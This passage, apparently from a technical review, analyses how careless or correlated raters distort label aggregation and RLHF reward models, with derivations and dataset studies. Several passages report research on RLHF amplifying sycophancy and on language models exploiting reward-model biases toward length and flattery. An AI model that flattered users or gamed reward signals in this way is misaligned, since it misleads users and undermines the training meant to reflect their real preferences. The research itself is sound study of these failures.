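Dawid–Skene does worse. The two skimmers always agree, so they often decide the majority. They match it on 79% of texts, compared with 77% for each attentive rater, so the method gives them slightly more weight. That moves the estimated labels towards the swear-word rule, which raises the skimmers' estimated accuracy further. With enough texts, the method ends up rating the skimmers as perfect and the attentive raters as 56% accurate, and its labels are right only 60% of the time.

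The error comes from assuming that raters are independent once the true label is known. Under that assumption, two people can agree on thousands of varied texts only if both are responding to the true label. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a survey of these methods, warns that raters who deliberately collude are especially damaging for the same reason. The skimmers break the assumption without colluding, because they happen to use the same shortcut.

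Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, found the same failure in real answers from AI systems. The experiment used 13 question-answering agents built on five language models. Six ran on the same weak model and tended to make the same mistakes. On 160 exam questions, majority voting was right 62% of the time and Dawid–Skene 50%. Dawid–Skene's answers matched the most common answer of the six weak agents on 98.8% of questions, and it ranked those agents as the most reliable. On simulated agents with independent errors, the same software was right 99.2% of the time and majority voting 97.8%, so the shared errors caused the failure.

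### Workers who use the same chatbot

Several workers who paste in answers from one chatbot resemble the six weak agents, except that the chatbot may be more accurate. If three of five raters submit the same chatbot's answers, the majority answer is always the chatbot's, so a chatbot that is right 90% of the time makes the panel right 90% of the time. Five attentive people who were each right 80% of the time would have reached 94%.

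Using different chatbots helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to choose the better of two replies and measured how strongly their errors were correlated. They converted the result into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. In the earlier example of five attentive raters with some misleading texts, *ρ* is 0.42, so the five are equivalent to about 1.9 independent raters.

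Ten judges built from five openly available models had errors with a correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. The formula describes how much random error remains in the judges' average error rate and does not directly predict the accuracy of a majority vote. But it shows why agreement among workers using different chatbots would be weaker evidence than it looks. Treating every vote as independent also made comparisons between AI systems look more certain than they were. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' tests, it turned an inconclusive result into a significant one.

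Human raters seem to be less alike than language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 people had also answered each question. The nine models were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes, while ten human answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8. Kohli estimated the human figure by drawing answers from the pooled totals, which don't show whether particular workers shared a habit or used the same chatbot. A real panel of crowdworkers could therefore be worth fewer independent votes.

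Dawid–Skene made little difference to Kohli's panels. It lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7% on one dataset, raised it from 88.7% to 89.5% on another, and barely changed it on two more. Kohli concludes that the problem comes from correlated votes and that better ways of combining them cannot solve it.

That conclusion is too strong, because methods that model the correlations have sometimes done much better. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) compared ways of combining six language models' judgments of whether online comments were toxic. Majority voting was right 69% of the time, and weighted voting that assumed independence was right 72% of the time. A method that also estimated which judges tended to vote together was right 79% of the time, and this method also did best on two other tasks.

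Balasubramanian and colleagues also proved that methods that assume raters err independently can keep making errors however many raters vote. In a simplified version of their example, raters judge harmless texts independently and lean towards "harmless". On harmful texts they all lean strongly in the same direction, usually towards "harmful" but 20% of the time towards "harmless". Each rater is right more than half the time on both kinds of text. If half the texts are harmful, voting with a large panel still gets 10% of all texts wrong, because it counts the raters' shared mistake as overwhelming evidence. A method that knew the pattern could identify harmful texts by how lopsided the vote was, whichever side won. Real raters are unlikely to be so predictable, but the proof shows that larger panels are not a general remedy.

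A simpler correction is to make each group of similar raters share one vote. When Berti-Equille gave one vote to each group of agents built on the same model, accuracy on the 160 exam questions rose from 62% to 72%, because the largest group was weak. In pools where the largest group was the most accurate, the correction usually reduced accuracy, typically by three to five points. Neither of two statistics that Berti-Equille tried could distinguish these cases without known answers. Similarly, a developer who finds that a third of the raters agree unusually often would not know whether those raters were using the same chatbot or were the ones who read the texts.

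On three of Berti-Equille's four tests, the single best agent, chosen using 20 labelled questions, was more accurate than every method of combining votes. A developer can't usually have one person label a whole dataset, but a few known answers can also show whether a group of like-minded raters is right. Hossain and colleagues used 100 trusted examples per dataset to choose between majority voting and three alternatives, and this process selected plain majority voting on all eight new datasets they tried.

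## How careless ratings change what a reward model learns

Majority voting needs several labels for the same item, and preference data often has only one. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a preference dataset in which most comparisons had a single labeler. *ResponseRank* (2025) starts from a dataset with four labels per comparison and keeps one at random to simulate typical RLHF data. If a pair's only label is careless, no other rater can outvote it. The reward model instead averages over labels from thousands of different pairs, so the damage depends on whether the careless choices follow a pattern the model can learn.

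### How choices become scores

The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two replies' scores into the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*A − *r*B))

Here *r*A and *r*B are the two scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, a gap of 2 means 88% and a gap of 3 means 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to the score of every reply to a prompt doesn't change these chances.

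Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If many raters label the same pair, the best gap is the one that predicts the share of them who chose A. Solving the formula for the gap gives

gap = ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)).

For example, if 80% of raters choose A, the gap is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. Direct preference optimization uses the same formula but computes the scores from the language model's own probabilities, so careless labels affect it the same way.

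### When careless raters flip a coin

Suppose attentive raters choose A with probability *P*, and a share *c* of the labels come from people who choose at random. The share of labels in favour of A is then

observed preference = (1 − *c*)*P* + *c*/2.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, use this as one of their two models of an annotator who does not always try. In the other, low effort directly shrinks the gap between the two replies' scores, so choices move towards 50–50, but the worse reply never becomes the more likely choice.

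Subtracting one half from both sides of the coin-flip formula gives (1 − *c*)(*P* − ½), which is positive whenever *P* is above one half, so the reply that attentive raters prefer still gets the higher score. With *c* = 0.2, an 80% preference becomes 74%, and the gap between the two scores falls from 1.39 to 1.05. When the two replies are close in quality, the developer needs about 1 / (1 − *c*)² times as many labels to tell which is better, or 56% more in this example.

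Careless ratings shrink large reward gaps the most. If attentive raters reject a dangerous reply 99% of the time, the gap should be 4.60. If 20% of ratings are coin flips, the observed rejection rate falls to 89% and the gap to 2.11. The reward model still ranks the dangerous reply lower, but penalizes it much less than it should.

Experiments confirm that reward models can tolerate a lot of random labelling. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports reward models' accuracy on two benchmarks when random labels replace some of the training labels.

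| Training labels replaced at random | Accuracy, first benchmark | Accuracy, second benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 66% |
| 50% | 76% | 63% |
| 75% | 72% | 60% |
| 100% | 53% | 45% |

Even with three-quarters of the labels random, the models scored clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. But random labels did more harm on difficult conversations and reasoning than on easier comparisons.

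*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) measured how random labeling errors affect the finished language model. It defined the noise rate as the share of labels reversed, so if 20% of labels are coin flips, the noise rate is 10%. Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional ten percentage points of noise reduced the trained model's win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase reduced it by 20 to 30 points. Later papers sometimes quote only the steeper figure, which applies when the labels are already close to random.

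The same study found that three types of noise did similar harm at equal rates, and concluded that the rate matters more than the type. That conclusion is plausible for errors that favour no particular kind of reply, but it does not hold when careless raters take the same shortcut.

### When careless raters pick the longer answer

Now suppose the same share *c* of labels come from people who glance at the screen and choose the longer reply without reading either. Let *P* be the probability that attentive raters prefer the longer one. Then

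observed preference for the longer reply = (1 − *c*)*P* + *c*.

The longer reply now wins whenever *P* is above (½ − *c*) / (1 − *c*), which is less than one half. It can win even when its score is up to −ln(1 − 2*c*) lower than the shorter reply's.

| Share who pick the longer reply unread | Longer reply wins if attentive preference for it exceeds | How much worse it can be |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0 |
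| 10% | 44% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 37.5% | 0.51 |
| 30% | 29% | 0.92 |
| 40% | 17% | 1.61 |
| 50% | 0% | no limit |

Suppose attentive raters prefer the shorter reply by 60% to 40%, and careless raters supply 20% of the labels. If the careless raters choose at random, the longer reply gets 42% of all labels, so the majority still matches the attentive raters' preference. If they always choose the longer reply, it gets 52% and the majority is reversed.

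As with voting, collecting more labels makes this mistake more certain. With 101 labels on that pair, the longer reply would win a majority about two times in three, and with 10,001 labels it would win almost every time.

In practice, each of the 10,001 labels would be for a different pair. The reward model can still learn to favor longer replies, because nearly every pair has one and the model learns from all the pairs together. Labels chosen by coin flip have no such common feature, so their effects on the scores mostly cancel out as the dataset grows.

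Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) show more generally, in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, that if a share *f* of labels come from raters whose preference has shifted by δ, the observed preference shifts by *f*δ. They had raters under psychological strain in mind, and their figures are illustrative, but the algebra applies to any shortcut raters take. They also point out that the shift remains even if every rater works independently.

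### Telling a preference for detail from a failure to read

The formula would be the same if the 20% had read both replies and sincerely preferred the longer one every time. The reward model would then be learning a real preference, and correcting it would be a mistake. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a detailed answer that suits one user and is too verbose for another. The labels alone can't show which case applies because they record which reply a rater preferred but not why, as *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out.

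A developer can change the replies to distinguish raters who like detail from raters who choose the longer reply without reading. Raters who did not read will choose the longer reply even when the extra length is repetition, when it contains a serious mistake, or when the user asked for a one-word answer, whereas raters who like detail should stop choosing it in these cases. A few such comparisons are better evidence of how someone is rating than a high overall rate of choosing long replies, which fits either explanation.

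*One Bias After Another* (2026) applied a similar test to reward models themselves. It used mathematics questions, because a correct answer stays correct when padded, and lengthened the answers to an average of 477 words. An older reward model scored the padded answers higher than the concise ones, while newer models sometimes overcorrected and scored them lower. The paper also cautions that length can be a useful cue, since longer replies may contain more information. A developer who discarded every label that favoured the longer reply would therefore lose many considered judgments.

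### Length and style in labels and reward models

Researchers have known for years that reward models favour long replies. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained one on WebGPT, a dataset of human choices between long answers to questions. Its scores correlated at 0.72 with length, although the raters had chosen the longer answer only slightly more often. When the researchers balanced the training data so that longer answers had no advantage, the correlation disappeared, but the model's accuracy in predicting human choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Much of that accuracy had apparently come from length.

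Careless raters cannot fully explain why reward models favor longer replies. Singhal and colleagues found almost as strong a correlation between length and reward, 0.67, in a dataset with no human judgments. A program had produced the preferred and rejected replies by giving a language model different instructions. A reward model can learn to favor length from any process that makes preferred replies slightly longer on average.

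*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked at style in 2,500 comparisons from the training data of several widely used reward models. When only one reply used a list or similar structure, that reply was marked as better 65.5% of the time. The figure was 54.4% when only one reply used technical jargon.

They then rewrote replies to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. The models they tested chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the more verbose version 60.1% of the time. Across five features, including flattery and vagueness, a feature's presence had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

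Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that training magnifies small imbalances in the labels. The 89.5% figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A reward model that learned the 65.5% preference exactly would score a structured reply 0.64 points above an otherwise identical one, so the structured reply would get the higher score every time, not 65.5% of the time. Even the slight preference for jargon, worth 0.18 points, would decide every pair that differed only in jargon.

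Comparing the models' choices with people's is more informative. For structure, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters on only about 15% of the rewritten pairs, so people seem to like lists too. If attentive raters had been indifferent to structure, about 31% of the original labels would have to come from people who picked the list without reading the replies. The true share was probably much smaller, because the raters who liked lists in the rewritten pairs were screened Prolific workers who had to explain each choice. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Those are better candidates for a learned shortcut, although raters who read the replies and were impressed by technical words could have produced that shortcut just as easily as raters who skimmed.

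The evidence shows that labels favour certain features and that reward models learn these preferences, but nobody knows what share of them comes from raters' inattention.

### Clicking the same side of the screen

A rater who always clicks the reply on the left does less lasting damage if the developer shuffles the order. The better reply is then on the left half the time, so the rater's choices have the same effect as coin flips. But if the developer always shows a new model's replies on the right, every such click counts against the new model, and more labels won't correct the error.

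Position effects among human raters seem to be small. Unlike most datasets, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) had three to five people label each pair. The second reply won 41.6% of the comparisons and the first won 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reply people read last may have made a stronger impression, but also that better models may have written more of the second replies. The second explanation fits their finding that the second reply had a similar advantage when annotators rated the helpfulness of each reply separately.

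Such totals can hide careless clicking, because people who always click left cancel out people who always click right. Showing the same pair twice with the order reversed avoids this problem. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), human raters gave the same verdict both times in more than 90% of cases. Clicking the same side twice reverses the verdict, so raters can have done this on less than 10% of the repeated pairs.

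The AI judge in *PARIKSHA* was also more than 90% consistent on this test, but those in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) kept the same verdict only 64.8% of the time. They chose whichever reply came first in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2%. Developers who replace careless raters with an AI judge therefore still need to shuffle the replies.

### How training magnifies the error

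The language model then trains to produce replies that score well. In the ideal case, the probability of each reply after training is proportional to

starting probability × *e*^(score / λ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. Training therefore multiplies the odds of one reply over another by *e*^(gap / λ). Because λ is usually well below 1, a small gap in scores can make a large difference to behaviour.

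The next table continues the example in which attentive raters prefer the shorter reply 60% to 40%. It is for a hypothetical language model that can give only these two replies, starts equally likely to give either, and trains with λ = 0.1.

| Labels | Learned advantage of the longer reply | Chance of the longer reply after training |
|---|---|---|
| All attentive | −0.41 | 2% |
| 20% coin flips | −0.32 | 4% |
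| 20% pick the longer reply | +0.08 | 69% |

The coin flips hardly matter here, but the shortcut makes the model usually give a reply that it should almost never give. With a weaker penalty of λ = 0.04, the chance of the longer reply would rise to 88%, even though only 52% of the labels favoured it. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the same problem when raters are evenly split between two options. A slight error in the scores can lead the trained model to choose one almost exclusively.

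Real language models choose among countless replies. For this case, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that ideal training makes a trait more common exactly when, among replies the starting model would give, those with the trait have a higher average *e*^(score / λ) than those without it. Here λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. When the penalty is strong, the condition reduces to replies with the trait scoring higher on average.

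They tested the idea on sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, the kept reply agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less often on the others. Raters may favour agreement for reasons other than carelessness, but selecting for high scores would similarly amplify a preference for length that came from careless labels.

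Singhal and colleagues observed this kind of growth in length. After training on the WebGPT reward model, the language model's average answer grew from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230. The answers that people had compared, from which the reward model had learned, averaged only 169 tokens. When the researchers compared answers of similar length before and after training, only 2% of the improvement in score remained. On the other two datasets, the improvement depended less on length, with 27% and 53% remaining.

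They also trained a language model with a reward based only on length. It beat the original model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for the model trained on the full WebGPT reward. The raters were simulated and may themselves have favoured long answers, so this does not show that people would have found the two trained models equally good.

Combining several reward models helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) averaged the scores of five reward models trained on the same labels. The average was more reliable than any single model's score, but language models still learned to write overly long summaries and formulaic answers, because all five reward models overrated such outputs. A vote among careless raters has a similar problem when they share a habit.

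Penalizing the shortcut directly can create a new problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a current reward model and subtracted points for length. The average reply fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Neither changed when they trained without the length penalty, so the penalty was responsible. This is probably because qualifications take up space and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. Fixing one shortcut therefore doesn't reveal what attentive raters would have wanted.

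### When carelessness varies from pair to pair

The two derivations assume that *c* is the same for every pair, but raters are probably more tempted to skim when the replies are long and technical. Careless labels then shrink the learned reward gap more on those pairs, even if the labels are only coin flips. Suppose attentive raters prefer the better reply 80% of the time on both short and long pairs. The learned gap is 1.21 if 10% of the labels on short pairs are coin flips, and 0.49 if 60% of the labels on long pairs are coin flips. The reward model still scores the better reply higher in both cases, but the language model gains much less reward for improving its long, technical replies.

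Errors that run against the better reply can reverse the order. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair its own probability ε that the recorded label is the opposite of the rater's real preference:

observed preference = (1 − ε)*P* + ε(1 − *P*).

The reward model learns to score the worse reply higher when ε, the probability that a label is reversed, is above one half. Random answers can't cause this, because even if every label were a coin flip, ε would be only one half. Raters would have to use a shortcut that usually leads them to the worse reply, such as choosing the more fluent of two answers when the fluent one contains the error.

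An average error rate can hide such reversals. If ε is 5% for nine-tenths of the pairs and 55% for the rest, the average is only 10%, but the reward model learns the wrong order for the tenth of pairs whose labels are mostly wrong. Xu and colleagues try to predict where labels are unreliable from the length of the replies, how hard the text is to predict, and how clearly the model being trained separates the two replies. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary training doesn't solve the problem by itself, because matching wrong labels is the best way to reduce the training error where they are common.

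The derivations also treat each pair separately, but a real reward model has to fit all its comparisons at once, so random errors can be more harmful than they first appear. Suppose reply A is 4 points better than reply D, B is 1.9 points better than C, and C is 1.9 points better than D. B is then 3.8 points better than D and slightly worse than A. If raters compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D, and 20% of labels are coin flips, the learned gaps are 2.05, 1.36 and 1.36. The model therefore scores B 2.72 points above D and A only 2.05 points above D, which wrongly puts B ahead of A. Each direct comparison still has the right winner, but the ranking of A and B is wrong because the large gap shrank more than the two small ones and nobody compared A with B.

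Attentive raters can also disagree in ways that no set of scores can represent. Swamy and colleagues give an example in which a group as a whole prefers A to C, C to D, and D to A. A reward model has to score one of them highest, and noise in the labels may decide which. Even with every careless label removed, the group would have no single correct ranking.

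## What has been found in the preference data that models learn from

Raters often contradict themselves in the few public datasets where researchers can check. Carelessness probably explains only part of this, because people with no settled opinion also contradict themselves, and some apparent contradictions turn out to be reasonable answers.

### Contradictions in two public datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two datasets whose raters came from Prolific. The first is from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people chatted with 21 language models. Each participant wrote an opening message, saw up to four replies from different models, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it to participants. The conversation then continued with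 the top-rated model, which gave two replies at each turn.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to rate 150 requests to a chatbot, from 0 to 100, by how harmful a helpful answer would be. Most of the requests were borderline, because the researchers wanted to study disagreement.

To find matching items, Ghafouri and colleagues measured how similar the prompts were in meaning, on a scale where identical texts score 1. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM, which contains exact repeats, and 0.7 in PluriHarms, which contains none. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the same rater's two scores differed by 15 points or more. Raters were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

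Both figures include pairs whose two items a careful rater should have scored differently. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies. In the other 70, the rater scored two different replies to the same prompt and may have preferred one.

In a wider PRISM sample, Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistency in 54.9% of 43,933 pairs at the same threshold. Most of these pairs are probably different replies to one prompt, since pairing the four opening replies in each of PRISM's 8,011 conversations would give about 48,000 pairs. The researchers also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs, which is much closer to the rate in the wider sample than to the overall rate of 19.9%.

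The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the prompts in three of the pairs asked for the same thing in different words, and that in the other four, one prompt was more harmful. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and its partner asked what personal details the school keeps about its pupils.

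In 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater had scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, which the researchers count as correct in a later analysis. Counting those cases as consistent lowers the rate from 35.7% to about 20%. The later analysis treated scores as inconsistent only if they differed by more than 30 points between equivalent prompts or by more than 15 points in the wrong direction, and 11.6% of cases met that definition.

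### The 44 exact repeats

The clearest contradictions are 44 PRISM cases in which one person gave different scores to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases into four types.

| Type | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference to report | 25 | A polite greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
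| Constructed preference: the rater improvises a judgment | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the rater is confused or not reading | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's message | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 | A chatbot agreeing with a political statement | 63 and 85 |

How the researchers classified a contradiction depended heavily on what the reply was about. If they could not think of any reason to prefer one score for a greeting over another, they classed the contradiction as a non-attitude, so it is not surprising that all 18 contradictions about greetings, thanks and similar exchanges ended up in that group.

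A rater who had not read the greeting could have produced the same scores. Carelessness might therefore explain only the four measurement artifacts, or it might also explain all 25 non-attitudes, for a total of 66% of the cases. It could also explain some of the constructed preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe what raters were thinking.

Some of the gaps may have a more ordinary cause in the design of PRISM. The whole task took 70 minutes on average, so most repeats were probably minutes apart, whereas Converse's interviews were months apart. After the first turn, both replies on a screen came from the same model, so some repeats may even have been identical replies shown together. Participants placed a slider without seeing a number, and Kirk and colleagues accept that this format makes a person's own scores noisier. That noise could explain a gap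 of 15 points, but not one of 90.

### How much of this is carelessness

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention cannot fully explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among people who pass attention checks. Everyone in the PluriHarms data passed such checks. Li and colleagues inserted three that told participants to choose a score in a certain range, such as 40 to 60, and excluded the eight of 108 people who failed any of them.

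The checks were good at removing people who ignored everything. Someone who placed the slider at random would land in a 20-point range about one time in five, and so would pass all three checks less than 1% of the time. But someone who answered a random fifth of the items carelessly would pass each check 84% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and all three 59% of the time. Many people whose attention lapsed occasionally could therefore still be in the data.

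The three equivalent pairs of prompts provide better evidence. Only 5% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart for the pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. The figure was 22% for the pair about finding security flaws in an app, and 24% for the pair requesting help with dangerously overriding a nuclear reactor's controls.

Two scores chosen at random between 0 and 100 differ by more than 30 points about 49% of the time. Since the figure for the easy pair was 5%, at most about 10% of raters answered both questions at random. If the same 10% also answered the technical questions at random, they would account for only about five of the 22 to 24 percentage points, so something about the technical prompts must explain the rest.

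On the reactor pair, one wording scored 79.6 on average and the other 64.7. People who ignored the text could not have produced this gap, because each participant saw the prompts in a different random order. The higher-scoring version mentioned ignoring alarms, while the other used more technical language for a similar request. Attentive people who knew little about reactors might have missed the danger in the technical version. Skimmers might have missed it too, so hasty reading could still be the main cause.

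To separate the two, researchers would need to know how long each person spent on each prompt, and whether the gap shrank when people had a reason to read carefully. Offering a "no preference" option would also let an attentive person without an opinion say so.

### Whether inconsistent raters are more lenient

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that less consistent raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average. For this comparison they measured inconsistency in a different way:

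1. They had three language models sort the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed.
2. For each rater and theme with at least five prompts, they calculated the variance of the rater's scores, a measure of how widely the scores were spread.
3. They divided this by the variance expected if they had picked the same number of that rater's scores at random. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores within a theme were no more alike than their scores in general.

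They then split the raters at the median ratio. The half with lower ratios gave the higher harm scores, and across all raters the correlation between the ratio and the average score was −0.65.

This ratio is a poor measure of self-contradiction. Prompts on one theme can range from harmless to dangerous, so a careful rater should give them different scores. A rater who gives 95 to everything that mentions children looks more consistent than one who distinguishes a worried parent's question from a predator's. The 13-point gap may mean that stricter raters draw fewer distinctions, not that unreliable raters are more lenient.

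Random clicking is unlikely to explain the gap. Li and colleagues included three plainly harmless requests, which received an average score of 6.6. Random scores average 50, so at most 13% of these ratings could have been random. If 13% of all ratings were random and all of them came from the less consistent half, they would make up 26% of that half's scores. They would lower its average by 13 points only if attentive people gave nearly every prompt the maximum score. Habitually leaving the slider near zero, or being more careless on the borderline prompts, could explain more of the gap.

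Filtering also changed fewer verdicts than the reported 18.6%. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters, took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful, and compared the results with votes drawn from all raters. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150.

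Even the 11% came from discarding half the raters, which is much more drastic than removing a few bad ones. The verdicts were also easy to change because so many of the prompts were borderline. Fewer verdicts should change in data that contain mostly clear cases.

Raters' demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, so it was hard to predict who would be inconsistent. Differences between themes explained more of the variation than differences between raters did, which is evidence against blaming a few bad workers. But some themes contain a wider range of prompts than others, so part of the difference between themes may come from the prompts themselves.

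Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering or reweighting raters improves a reward model. Inconsistent scores may do less harm than they seem to, because a preference label records only which reply the rater judged better. Someone who scores every reply 20 points lower after an hour of rating will still prefer the same replies.

### Estimated noise in public datasets

Pan and colleagues estimated what share of the labels in five public datasets were wrong, and their figures ranged from 1% to 48%. They used Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a model trained on other labels from the same data predicts a different one with high confidence.

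| Dataset | Source of the labels | Items | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The two high figures are not error rates, because Pan and colleagues modelled each reply separately, while HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two replies people preferred. People tend to prefer a mediocre reply to a bad one but not to a good one, so nobody can reliably predict its label without seeing the reply it was compared with.

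A simple case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose replies vary evenly in quality, each is paired with another at random, and the better one always wins. A reply that is better than 70% of the others then wins 70% of the time. The best possible judge who sees only one reply at a time would predict a win for every reply in the top half and a loss for the rest. That judge would disagree with 25% of the labels, even though every label is correct.

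The other three datasets score each reply separately, so they don't have this problem. SHP is also poor evidence about crowdworkers because its preferences are inferred from the votes of unpaid Reddit users.

The low figures are also uncertain because Cleanlab looks for labels that depart from the general pattern, so it can miss errors that create the pattern. If many raters choose the longer reply without reading, the program may flag the labels of attentive raters who chose the shorter one.

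Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *CleanRM* that the error rate for each item generally cannot be worked out from noisy labels alone, so they assume that the developer also has a few trusted labels.

The paper's example shows how easily a difference in taste can be counted as an error. One reply offers practical help and the other offers sympathy. The paper describes both as reasonable, but it treats the practical reply as the true preference and choices of the sympathetic one as noise. A reward model trained to correct such "noise" would learn to ignore the people who prefer sympathy.

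Some disagreement reflects who the raters are. In PluriHarms, people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm scores, and more educated people gave lower ones. Such traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues included interactions between them. Most of the remaining variation came from differences between prompts or had no identified cause, so it can't all be attributed to values or carelessness.

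### Agreement rates and a commercial case

*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022, OpenAI) reports that the raters who labelled its training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022, Anthropic) reports about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. The HH-RLHF dataset comes from the Anthropic project.

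An agreement rate can't show how many raters were careless. If all attentive raters made the same choice, 73% agreement would mean that about 32% of the ratings were coin flips. But the rate would also be 73% if everyone read carefully and 84% preferred the same reply in each pair, because 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73. Raters who all chose the longer reply without reading would agree every time.

There is less evidence about the data that companies buy privately. Futurism describes internal documents, obtained by the magazine *Inc.*, about a project to train Google's models that Scale AI was supposed to staff with subject experts. According to the documents, contractors flooded the project with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by a chatbot. Many reportedly still got paid. This second-hand account is evidence that worthless answers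 enter commercial projects, but it doesn't show how common they are.

### Experiments that add errors on purpose

Nobody knows which labels in a real dataset are wrong, so researchers often add errors themselves, usually by reversing labels at random, and measure the damage. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* found that training still helped with 45% of labels reversed, which is equivalent to replacing 90% of them with coin flips. Training did harm at 50%, where the labels contained no information.

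Random errors in the training labels make a model worse, even when training still helps. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), a method designed to resist noise matched human preferences 66.2% of the time with no added errors, and 58.8% after researchers reversed 40% of the training labels. An older method fell from 63.5% to 55.3%. The data came from HH-RLHF, whose raters often disagreed with Anthropic's researchers, so even a perfect model might not have scored much higher.

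Researchers still often test training methods by reversing preference labels at random. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) compares methods when 0%, 20% and 40% of labels are reversed. Such tests are easy to repeat, but they don't reproduce the habits of careless crowdworkers.

A few recent experiments have tested more structured errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* tested both random labels and a systematic shift in how raters used the scale. The shift barely changed the reward model's accuracy and did much less damage than the random labels.

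A shift in how people use a scale probably does little harm because, unlike a preference for long replies, it isn't tied to any feature of the replies. This doesn't necessarily contradict the argument that systematic errors are worse.

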